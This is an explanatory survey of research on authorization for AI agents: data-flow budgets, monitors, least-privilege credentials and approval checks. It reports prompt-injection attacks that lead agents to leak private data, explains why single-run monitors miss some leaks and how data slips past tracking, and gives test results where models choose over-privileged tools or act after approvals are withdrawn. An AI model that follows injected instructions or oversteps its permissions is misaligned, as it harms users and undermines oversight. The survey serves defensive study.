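- B(salaries) = {screen, HR folder}
- B(benchmarks) = {screen, HR folder, email, websites}
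- Pass(summarise) = {screen, HR folder, email}

The only destinations in all three sets are the screen and the HR folder, so B(summary) = {screen, HR folder}. When the agent tries to email the summary, ChainCaps blocks the call because the budget doesn't include email. The agent can still show the summary to the user. If it summarised only the benchmarks, the budget would be {screen, HR folder, email} and the email would go out.

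Translating or reformatting the summary doesn't get around the restriction, because each further step can remove permitted destinations but never add one. Jiang and colleagues prove that if ChainCaps allows a call without an exception, every source that contributed to the call had permission for that destination from the start. An operator can make an exception with a signed token that works only once and only for that call.

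Adding a second source to a document can therefore reduce the number of places the document may go, but never increase it. For example, if a legal memo may go only to the legal folder and salaries only to the HR folder, the agent can't save a summary of both anywhere. By contrast, a principal who gains a second credential can do at least as much as before, and sometimes more than the two credentials allow separately.

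Simpler systems label data "secret" or "public", which can't express a rule such as "HR folder but not email". Four destinations allow 2⁴ = 16 possible budgets, so a label-based system would need 16 labels to cover every case. ChainCaps needs only four yes-or-no entries for each value.

The hardest part is knowing which data went into a message, because ChainCaps can monitor an agent's calls but not how the model produces its text. It therefore also keeps a budget for the model's context (all the text it is working from) and narrows that budget whenever the agent reads something restricted. In the example, an agent that has read the salaries can't then email anybody the lunch menu, because ChainCaps can't rule out that the message contains salary data.

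### How well the rule worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 legitimate jobs. Five models attempted each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without. An attack succeeded if restricted data reached a destination outside its source's budget, or helped authorise an action there.

| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with ChainCaps | Legitimate jobs completed with ChainCaps |
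|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Most of the remaining attacks moved data where ChainCaps couldn't track it, for example by writing a script that ran later. The checks took about 0.13 milliseconds per call. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that focus on dangerous combinations, so the percentages measured without ChainCaps don't show how often agents leak data in ordinary offices.

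False alarms can be more common than the last column suggests. In a separate set of hard legitimate cases, ChainCaps raised false alarms in 45%. Resetting the context budget at the start of each task reduced this to 20%. The reset is safe only if the agent starts afresh, because notes it keeps from an earlier task could still contain restricted data.

### One wrong entry in a list of tools

ChainCaps relies on a manifest, a file that lists what each tool reads and where its output may go. With manifests written by experts, it blocked every attack in one test and let every legitimate job finish. It blocked 90.9% of attacks with manifests written from a checklist, but only 27.3% with naive manifests, which also caused half of the legitimate jobs to fail.

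Even a high blocking rate can hide a serious gap, as Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, points out. Suppose a company has M confidential sources, and each has a probability p of a manifest entry that wrongly lets its data out. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one source is open is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If 8% of manifest entries are wrong (p = 8%), the manifests block 92% of attacks however many tools there are. In Karunanithi's simulations, a catalogue of 10 tools has three confidential sources, so the chance that at least one of them is open is 1 − 0.92³ = 22%. A catalogue of 200 tools has 60 such sources, and the chance is 99%. To keep that chance at 5% with 60 sources, the error rate would have to be below one entry in a thousand.

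Real errors are less independent than this. Karunanithi had 15 language models write manifests and found that a model that was too permissive about one source was often too permissive about others. With errors clustered this way, the 200-tool catalogue behaved as if it depended on about five separate decisions instead of 60, and the chance of an open source fell to about 35%. On 114 real tools, the models' manifests blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the 15 models left at least one path open.

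When given only the tools' descriptions, the three most capable models were too permissive in 27 of 57 entries for confidential sources. When they were also given the company's policy, they were too permissive in none. An open path leads to a leak only if an agent or an attacker finds it.

### A leak that appears only across two runs

The salary leak happens within one run (the sequence of actions an agent takes on one job), so a monitor that follows the data through the run can catch it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider class of problems that includes leaks that can't be detected from any single run. It defines a compositional authorization failure as a run, or a set of runs, in which every action passes its own check but the actions together violate the policy for the job.

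That policy has five parts. The agent must stay within the user's task. Its disclosures must depend only on information that its purpose entitles it to use. Its output must not draw on untrusted sources in forbidden ways. Its disclosures must stay within the user's consent, both individually and in total. Any authority it received from others must be rechecked before the agent uses it.

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the part about purpose with a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when she is free or busy, but not why. Consider two runs in which the same slots are free and only the reason for a busy slot differs:

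| Run | Reason for a busy slot | Free slots include | Slot the assistant offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An ordinary meeting | 10 and 11 | 10 |
| B | A confidential interview | 10 and 11 | 11 |

In both runs, the assistant reads the calendar and truthfully offers a free slot, and no message mentions the interview. But a colleague who knows the pattern can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview. The assistant let the interview affect which slot it offered, although its purpose covered only whether each slot was free.

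Formally, the purpose rule applies to every pair of runs t and t′:

if request(t) = request(t′) and view(t) = view(t′), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′).

Here view(t) is the part of the information that the purpose authorises, in this case the free and busy times. Runs A and B have the same request and view but different disclosures, so together they break the rule.

A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm provably can't detect any violation of this rule.

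1. The rule compares runs with each other. An agent that only ever produced one run would comply, because a run always discloses the same thing as itself.
2. Flagging any single run could therefore be a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can't flag any run, so it misses every violation.

For example, an assistant that offers slot 11 regardless of what the user is doing leaks nothing, but on the day of the interview its run looks exactly like run B. A monitor therefore can't flag run B without also flagging the harmless assistant. Using a more capable model as the monitor doesn't change this, because the run doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

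Detecting such leaks requires accepting false alarms, auditing many runs afterwards, or comparing runs while the agent is working. Comparing runs isn't conclusive either, because a language model's output is partly random. An assistant that picks randomly between two free slots will sometimes offer different ones in different runs without leaking anything, so an auditor has to collect many runs and test for a statistical link.

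If the ChainCaps budget for calendar details didn't include email, the assistant couldn't email any offer after reading them. That would prevent the leak, but the false alarms would remain, because an assistant that wasn't leaking anything couldn't schedule the meeting either.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the rule about purpose. A monitor can check the other four parts of the policy within a single run if it records enough. Pandey and colleagues reviewed six published safeguards for agents against their eight kinds of failure and found that the strongest could detect seven. None compares two runs, so all six miss the calendar leak. The reviewers rated the safeguards from their published designs, without running the software.

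The theorem also concerns detection, but designers can often prevent the leak. If the part of the assistant that writes the offer receives only free and busy times, the reason for a busy slot can't influence the offer. This applies least privilege to what the agent reads, and a credential that reveals only those times would enforce it. However, the assistant then can't use the reasons to help the user, for instance by suggesting that they move an unimportant meeting.

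Someone also has to define what a purpose authorises. Pandey and colleagues expect this to take considerable judgement in realistic work, and a wrong definition changes which disclosures count as violations. The theorem also does not show that real agents leak in this way, which experiments would have to test.

### What the models did in tests

In one experiment, nine language models judged the calendar runs one action at a time. The scenario had ten versions, each repeated three times.

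| What the judges saw | Result |
|---|---|
| The leaking runs, one action at a time | Eight judges blocked nothing in 30 trials, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked something in three |
| An obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider | All nine blocked it in all 30 trials |
| Both leaking runs side by side | Eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick in 17 |

Kimi-K2.6 also blocked something in one of 30 harmless trials, so its three blocks are probably ordinary caution. The judges who approved the leaking runs lacked the information they needed, so their approvals weren't mistakes. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem more than it exposes a weakness in the models. The last row is more useful because it suggests that current models could help with audits. But an auditor would first have to produce pairs of runs that differ only in the hidden reason, which is much easier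 in a test than in a working office.

A second experiment used a live agent and tested for a failure that a single run does reveal. The agent, based on Qwen3-30B, had a calendar task in which each disclosure could pass its own check while the total exceeded what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, it exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose made little difference, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures eliminated the failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

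The running total is an effective fix that adds little overhead, at least in a small test with a clear limit. It works because the monitor keeps a record of what the agent has already disclosed. A guard that keeps no record of approved actions can miss a forbidden combination, just as a reviewer who checks grants one at a time can.

Pandey and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none of the failures they tested for. It refused all ten injected instructions, which are commands hidden in material an agent reads. It stayed within a narrow consent limit in ten other trials, and in 80 scheduling trials its offers didn't depend on the hidden reason. Because the samples are small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% for each set of ten trials and 3.7% for the scheduling trials, at 95% confidence.

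An early analysis of the scheduling test seemed to show a significant hidden signal in Sonnet's answers, the opposite of the final result. When the researchers read the answers, they found that Sonnet had offered identical slots in both conditions and that their program had been counting a word that appeared more often in one condition. Anyone who compares runs automatically could make the same mistake.

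In tests with invented personal data, however, *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude and DeepSeek models put protected details into tool calls in 40 of 90 sessions where the policy forbade it. A company should therefore check a model's actions even if that model has a good record, especially since the company may replace it within months.

### Counting other agents' actions as one's own

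A company can also split the salary job between two agents, so that one reads the spreadsheet and the other sends the email. Neither agent can then leak the salaries alone, but they can do it together if the first passes its summary to the second, even if they never exchange a credential.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. This extends the policy of counting derivable access as held. Closure covers what a principal can obtain for itself, while effective autonomy also includes what it might get another agent to do.

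In this model, agent U can influence agent V if they have a point of contact and the possible influence reaches a threshold that the company chooses. They have a point of contact if U can write to something V reads or if the two can message each other.

To measure the influence, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments and teams below. The distance between two different resources is

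d = F × 2^(−(2D + 1)),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. When agents meet through a shared resource, the influence of U on V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. Resources in distant parts of the company get a high value, because an agent that affects both crosses more internal boundaries.

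In one of Parisel's examples, a finance agent can write to the wire transfer system and to a queue of signing authorisations. An engineering agent reads that queue and a software release manifest. Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top of the tree, so D = 1 and the second factor is 2^(−3) = 1/8. The transfers and the manifest are both sensitive enough for F = 1.75. The finance agent's influence is therefore

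1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875.

The threshold in the example is also 0.21875, and values at or above it count, so the link is just strong enough. With a threshold of 0.22, the link would disappear. Parisel deliberately set the threshold to match the distance between Finance and Engineering.

The finance agent's effective autonomy now includes everything the engineering agent can do. A separate limit of 0.5 applies to how far apart the actions of any one agent may be:

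| Actions counted | Greatest distance between them | Within the 0.5 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The finance agent's own | 1.75 × 1/32 = 0.055 | Yes |
| The finance agent's and the engineering agent's | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.219 | Yes |
| One agent's, covering audit evidence and legal records | 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 | No |

Both agents in the transfer example pass this test, but the model still flags them as a pair. An entry in the signing queue can release access to the manifest, so the finance agent can approve access for an agent that it also influences. A clerk who can sway the colleague whose payments she approves poses the same problem. To pass overall, a company must keep every agent within the limit, explicitly authorise each link between agents, and have no flagged pairs.

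Parisel presents the method as a conservative screen. It assumes that if one agent can influence a second, the first could use all of the second agent's permissions, even though the second might ignore a message or have no reason to act on it. It also treats every messaging channel as working in both directions, because a reply can carry instructions back to the sender. People should therefore review any combination the method links, but an agent may not have used that combination or be able to use it.

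The threshold can also make the screen too lenient. Another pair of agents in the example share a queue, but everything one can write and the other can read through it lies within the same finance team. The influence is 1.75 × 1/128 = 0.014, which is below the threshold, so the model drops the link. The screen could therefore miss a harmful combination inside one team, however sensitive the team's files are. It seems safer to use the threshold to decide which links to review first than to assume the others are harmless.

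Parisel acknowledges other gaps in the model. It ignores time, so it can't account for an approval expiring before another agent uses it. It treats reading a file and deleting it as equally serious because both actions concern the same resource. The results also depend on the tree, the sensitivity ratings and the two limits, which the company must set. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many useful or false warnings it would give at a real one.

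### Advice on combined access across tools

Practical guidance has begun to cover the same problem. In July 2026, Microsoft warned about agents connected to several systems at once, such as a mailbox, shared files, support tickets and source code. Each connection may seem fairly safe by itself, but together they let the agent link information across systems and take combinations of actions that nobody approved. In Microsoft's description, a team starts by giving an agent read access because its first job only requires reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants broader access than the agent needs and never revisits the decision.

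Microsoft's main recommendation for this problem is to use tools that analyse an agent's permissions together, because several reasonable roles can add up to a dangerous one. It also advises companies to:

- use separate roles for gathering information and for making changes
- require extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes privileges
- grant stronger access only for the length of a task, and withdraw it automatically afterwards
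- have every service check each request itself, without trusting the program that coordinates the agent

This is sensible advice, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how well it works. Separating reading from writing would help if an agent that only gathers information never gets permission to send it. It wouldn't prevent the salary leak if one agent held both roles, or if the reading agent passed its summary to another agent that could send email. The review of combined permissions therefore has to cover agents that work together as well as each agent's own tools.

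### Do these rules make agents useless?

People use agents to combine information from many places and act on it, so rules that restrict such combinations are likely to block some useful work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that earlier systems with strict rules on data flow reduced the share of tasks completed on one benchmark by up to 30%. These systems combine permissions much as ChainCaps does. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both.

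Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because in practice an unprotected agent has to ask a person before every important action. They therefore also counted how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed. The table shows their results with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|
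| Asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when an action breaks a data-flow rule | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides, which also hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, which also knows the rules when it plans | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of Fides, needs fewer approvals because it asks better questions. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user once whether to trust the email instead of asking about each job. Fewer questions may also improve security, because people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. The figures are based on the assumption that people approve every action a task needs. They also cover only protection against attacks, although a person reviewing an action might also catch an ordinary mistake that a data-flow rule would allow.

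These rules can reduce how much supervision an agent needs if the alternative is asking a person each time. They seem burdensome compared with letting an agent act without rules or human approval, but that agent is also the most likely to send out the salaries.

Some legitimate work will always look like a leak to a system that tracks where data came from. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one such system in *AGATE* and found that it blocked at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing jobs. Five of the eight blocked actions reused a file's contents for legitimate reasons, because the job involved the same kind of copying that the system was looking for. They didn't measure how many jobs failed as a result, so the number may be lower than six.

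How often a restriction blocks legitimate work also depends on the task. *NOMOS* (2026) tests a rule that lets an agent act only on targets the user has named. The agent can follow the instruction "send the report to Priya". If it is told to "send the report to whoever owns the project", it has to look up the name in a document, and the rule blocks the message because an attacker could have put a false name there. *NOMOS* finds that no adjustment within the rule solves this problem, because the rule can't distinguish a genuine name the agent found from one an attacker planted.

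The objection is therefore strongest for a general assistant that reads everything and can write to anyone. It is much weaker for an agent with a defined job, which seldom reads restricted data and sends messages in the same session. Companies can make this combination rarer by giving unrelated tasks to separate sessions, which is how ChainCaps cut its false alarms on hard cases by more than half. They could also mark only their most sensitive data as restricted, so that an agent could still send harmless emails after reading most other files. But the agent could then leak data from any sensitive source that someone forgot to mark, as Karunanithi's catalogues show.

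## Giving agents narrower credentials for each task

Rules about where data may go limit what an agent can do with its permissions. A company can also give the agent fewer permissions and change them for each task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, explain why this is difficult, using the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. Its user signs in with an older type of access token that covers every repository she can use. The assistant can then call about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools, with access to just that repository.

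The extra access is dangerous because strangers can post issues in a public repository. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported that an instruction hidden in a public repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could read only one repository would have prevented this. But the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and then to work in another repository. Asking her to approve each new permission offers limited protection, since Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

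### Agents that pick a stronger tool than they need

A broad token would matter less if agents always chose the weakest tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven language models do this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each had a task and six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with more access than the task required. In one, the agent had to change an employee's manager and could either submit the normal HR form or write directly to the employee database, which skipped the usual checks.

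Every tool could complete the task by itself. Two AI models and then human reviewers confirmed this, because choosing a stronger tool is reasonable if the ordinary ones can't do the task. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. The agent had five turns in which to retry, try another tool or stop. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

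Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made agents less careful. GPT-5.2 picked a stronger tool immediately in only five scenarios, but it switched to a stronger tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably make it more careful with permissions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, this training cut a harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training a model specifically to prefer weaker tools worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices to 27.0% of scenarios. That rate is still high enough that a company would need to limit the credentials as well.

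### Borrowing access from a budget

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege, in which an agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others when it needs them. Its owner decides in advance which permissions it may borrow. A separate program, the issuer, lends each one for a limited time, and each loan draws on a budget that refills.

The organisation can also forbid some combinations of access regardless of budget. The main one comes from Meta's "rule of two", under which an agent can't have all three of untrusted input, private data and a way to affect the outside world in the same session.

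The cost per minute is

s × Σ(h · w),

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h is at least 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of that combination already present. With one of the three properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

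In the worked example, the agent can already read public issues, so its session contains untrusted input from the start. Before any increase in h, the costs are:

| Borrowed access | Total weight | Properties present | s | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public repository's code | 1 | Untrusted input | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Read and write that code | 4 | Untrusted input, outside effects | 3 | 12 |
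| Read one private repository | 1 | Untrusted input, private data | 3 | 3 |

To fix the build, the agent reads the code for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six and returns both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units, including a small increase for the second request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

In a second task, the agent follows a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. It borrows access to one private repository per minute, and each request uses more of its budget than the last. It doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth, and when the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws access to the first eight. The agent also tries twice to publish through a public repository. The issuer refuses both times, even though the agent has lost access to the private repositories by the second attempt, because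 their contents may still be in its context.

These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible, and no AI model took part. In the simulation, the ban on combinations prevented the leak. The budget alone would not have protected the code, because the agent had access to each private repository for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy it.

The ban covers only access that the issuer knows about. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the issuer does not account for credentials stored inside tools. If a private repository contains a cloud password, the issuer records only that the agent may read one repository, not that it can also enter the cloud account.

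### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

The elastic scheme shows the agent how much of its budget each choice would use, in the hope that it will choose options that use less. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this idea without a budget or enforcement. They ran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In some runs they also told the agent to follow least privilege and to retry a failed tool before using a stronger one.

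The table gives the results for the five larger models. In each cell, the first figure is for agents with no help, the second for labels alone, and the third for labels with the instruction.

| Model | Used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without using a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4%, 19.1%, 2.9% | 18.8%, 21.5%, 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6%, 5.7%, 0.9% | 3.9%, 5.7%, 30.7% |
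| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0%, 5.5%, 1.7% | 5.5%, 14.2%, 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7%, 2.4%, 0.0% | 50.9%, 52.4%, 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.9% | 11.9%, 14.7%, 20.0% |

On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a stronger tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before switching to the same stronger tool. The benchmark's main measure doesn't count this as a failure, although any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second try. With labels and the instruction, the agent retried the first tool and succeeded.

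An agent can also have a low rate of over-privileged choices because it gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished.

Parkinson and colleagues added labels about response time as a control, and these did not reduce early use of stronger tools in any of the eight models. The information about privilege therefore seems to have caused the improvement. Privilege labels are easy to add and worthwhile, but Qwen3.5-397B still used a stronger tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios when it had both the labels and the instruction. The labels also do little against an attacker who controls the agent and wants the stronger tool.

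### Computing permissions from the task description

A company can instead decide an agent's permissions before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that does this in three stages.

1. A fixed list sets the most that each department's agents may have.
2. A classifier, a small language model trained for this purpose, reads the task description and scores each of 15 permissions from 0 to 1. In the main comparison, the riskiest permissions needed a score of 0.7, the middle group 0.5 and the least risky 0.3.
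3. Written rules break up dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy lets that department combine them.

The agent gets only the permissions that pass all three stages. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments, then tested it on another 100 alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model.

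| Result on the 100 test tasks | Small classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked at least one permission the task needed | 21% | 11% |
| Had at least one permission the task didn't need | 23% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for use in a company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could have a wrong denial, and the precision of the grants had to be at least 0.90. None of the settings met both. A wrong denial either stops the task or sends a request to a person, so wrong denials in one of every five tasks would probably annoy people enough to bring back broad permissions.

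The excess grants were concentrated in a few permissions. At the recommended, slightly stricter thresholds, permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of them. This permission covers both harmless and confidential tables, so even a better classifier couldn't give an agent access to only the harmless ones. Noyan suggests splitting the permission by how sensitive the data is.

To measure the overall benefit, Noyan gives each permission 1 to 3 points according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points. The department lists alone removed 27.9% of these points, and the complete system removed 84.4%, leaving an average of 4.85. Wrong denials also raise the percentage removed, so a system that denied everything would reach 100%. The complete system wrongly denied at least one permission in 23% of tasks.

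The rules about pairs removed nothing more after the classifier ran. When Noyan left the classifier out and applied the rules to each department's full list, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks out of 600. Of these, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair. It would be better to apply such rules when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but Noyan has not tested this.

### When a withheld credential can be found elsewhere

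Noyan argues that a credential withheld from an agent "cannot be misused", however capable the agent is, but this is true only if the agent can't get the credential another way. If G is the set of grants and x is the withheld credential, the system ensures that x is not in G, but the company needs x to be outside Cl(G), the closure of G, which contains everything the agent can obtain by using or combining its grants.

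In the backup example, a perfect classifier would give the server agent its two read permissions and withhold the deployment token, which the agent doesn't need for its work. The agent could still derive the token from what it can read, but the token would count as removed in the score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also relied on credentials that nobody had given them.

Counting derivable access would change the score. If an agent with the average 4.85 points could use one of its remaining permissions to get a credential worth 3 points, its score would rise to 7.85, and the reduction would fall from 84.4% to 74.7%. A low-risk permission, such as reading an internal wiki, should score as high-risk if somebody has pasted a powerful password there.

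The claim is much stronger for credentials created only when a task needs them. If the deployment service creates a token for one release and cancels it afterwards, last night's backup can't contain a working copy. Task-based permissions therefore work best when a company also replaces its permanent credentials with temporary ones. Even then, the agent may be able to request a token itself or get another agent to request one.

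None of the test tasks were adversarial. Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker can alter the task description, and plans to test such attacks later.

### Macaroons: tokens that a holder can only narrow

An agent that hands part of its work to a second agent should pass on less access than it has. Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the first agent do this without contacting the issuer. They use the same one-way calculation as some key hierarchies.

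The calculation uses HMAC, a keyed hash function. HMAC turns a key and a message into a short value, from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. The issuer has a secret root key K and calculates the first signature from the token's identifier:

s_0 = HMAC(K, identifier).

Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction c_1, such as "repository A only", by replacing the signature with

s_1 = HMAC(s_0, c_1).

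A second restriction, c_2, gives s_2 = HMAC(s_1, c_2). The token contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest signature. To check the token, the service starts from K, repeats every step and compares the result with the token's signature. It then checks that the request obeys all the restrictions.

A toy version can replace HMAC with (key + message)² mod 101, using a root key of 20 and a number for each message.

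| Step | Message | Its number | New signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer creates the token | Identifier | 5 | (20 + 5)² mod 101 = 19 |
| The first agent narrows it | Repository A only | 8 | (19 + 8)² mod 101 = 22 |
| The first agent narrows it again | Read only | 4 | (22 + 4)² mod 101 = 70 |

The first agent passes on the token with signature 70. If the second agent deletes "read only", the service calculates 22, which doesn't match 70, and rejects the token. To get write access, the second agent would have to recover 22 from 70. It could do this in the toy version by trying all 101 numbers, but it can't reverse HMAC.

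Each derivation rule here needs only one signature and produces only a narrower token. Two agents that pool narrowed macaroons therefore can't derive the broader token those macaroons came from. But an agent that makes a narrower copy keeps its own access. The first agent still has the token with signature 19, so an owner who doesn't trust that agent has to narrow the token before handing it over.

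### Two narrow tokens in the same hands

A macaroon's restrictions apply only to that macaroon. Suppose the storage service gives the server agent a macaroon that only allows it to read last night's backup, and the configuration store gives it another that only allows it to read one group of settings. Both expire in an hour. Each issuer has followed least privilege based on the information available to it. If those settings include the backup's key, the agent can still decrypt the backup and obtain the deployment token, which may work long after both macaroons have expired.

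The random numbers that protect attribute-based keys from pooling wouldn't help here, because one agent rightfully holds both macaroons and each works without the other. The agent combines the information it gets by using them, not the macaroons themselves. The storage service could refuse to serve anyone who also has access to the store, but it would need a reliable way to tell who does.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unresolved gaps: limiting the combined effect of an agent's permitted actions, and enforcing rules at the moment the agent acts. Several existing techniques partly close these gaps.

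### Binding tokens and recording who passed them on

An issuer can bind a token to a private key that only the holder has, so that the holder must prove it has the key each time it uses the token. Two internet standards, mutual TLS and DPoP, support this. A thief who copies such a token from a log or a backup can't use it from another machine without the key.

Binding the deployment token to the company's release pipeline would make the copy in the backup useless to the server agent. Binding the two macaroons to the agent wouldn't break the path, because the agent is their rightful holder. It also wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the agent's machine from using them there. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found the same limit when they tested bound tokens. An attacker who could also present the victim's machine identity could use a stolen token.

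Token exchange lets an agent pass work to another agent without sharing its own token. The first agent asks a token service to issue a new token for the second. The new token records on whose behalf the second agent is acting, so an investigator can trace an action back through the agents to the person who started the task. The service can also give the second agent less access than the first. But the token exchange standard, as Dantuluri and Sundi read it, only partly covers this narrowing and doesn't bind the new token to its holder.

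A token's record shows how an agent got that token, but doesn't list the agent's other credentials. If one service handled the requests for both read tokens in a task, it could detect that together they give stronger access and refuse to issue the second. If two services handled the requests, each would have a record of only one token, so neither could detect the combination unless someone compared their records.

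### Brokers that act for the agent

A broker between an agent and its tools can hold the real credentials, check each request and make the call itself. As with a hardware key store, a hijacked agent can't copy the credentials, but it can still use them through the broker for any request the rules allow.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested a small broker of their own. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on these ideas. Agents received short-lived tokens, each bound to one agent and limited to its part of the task, and the broker checked these tokens at every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked agent could carry out an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

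Both figures follow largely from the setup, because one system gave every agent full access and the other gave each agent only what its task needed. The test shows that the broker enforced its limits with little overhead, but not how well a company would choose those limits for real tasks.

A broker also hides only the credentials it manages. If the server agent asks it to read the configuration store, the response will contain the backup's key. A broker that also handles reads of the backup could block the second read, but only if somebody had already realised that the two reads are dangerous together and written a rule against the combination.

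### Checking approval when an action takes effect

An approval can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that the service making a change should check, in the same uninterrupted step, that a current approval covers exactly that change. The proposal draws on 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other five, something had changed since the approval. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

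Separate checks can also pass by relying on different approvals. Suppose approval 3 allows an agent to update version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and its owner gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. One check tests whether any approval is still valid, and approval 3 is. Another tests whether any evidence matches the current version, and the evidence from approval 4 does. The update passes both checks, although no valid approval covers version 8.

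To prevent this, each piece of evidence must name the approval it belongs to, and the service must accept only a complete set from one approval.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes on their own. Five models worked on tasks in which somebody withdrew an approval or changed a condition partway through. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change.

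| Model | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The stronger models nearly always respected a notice, but a company can't count on one arriving in time. In some runs without a notice, the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change, so only the service could have prevented the mistake.

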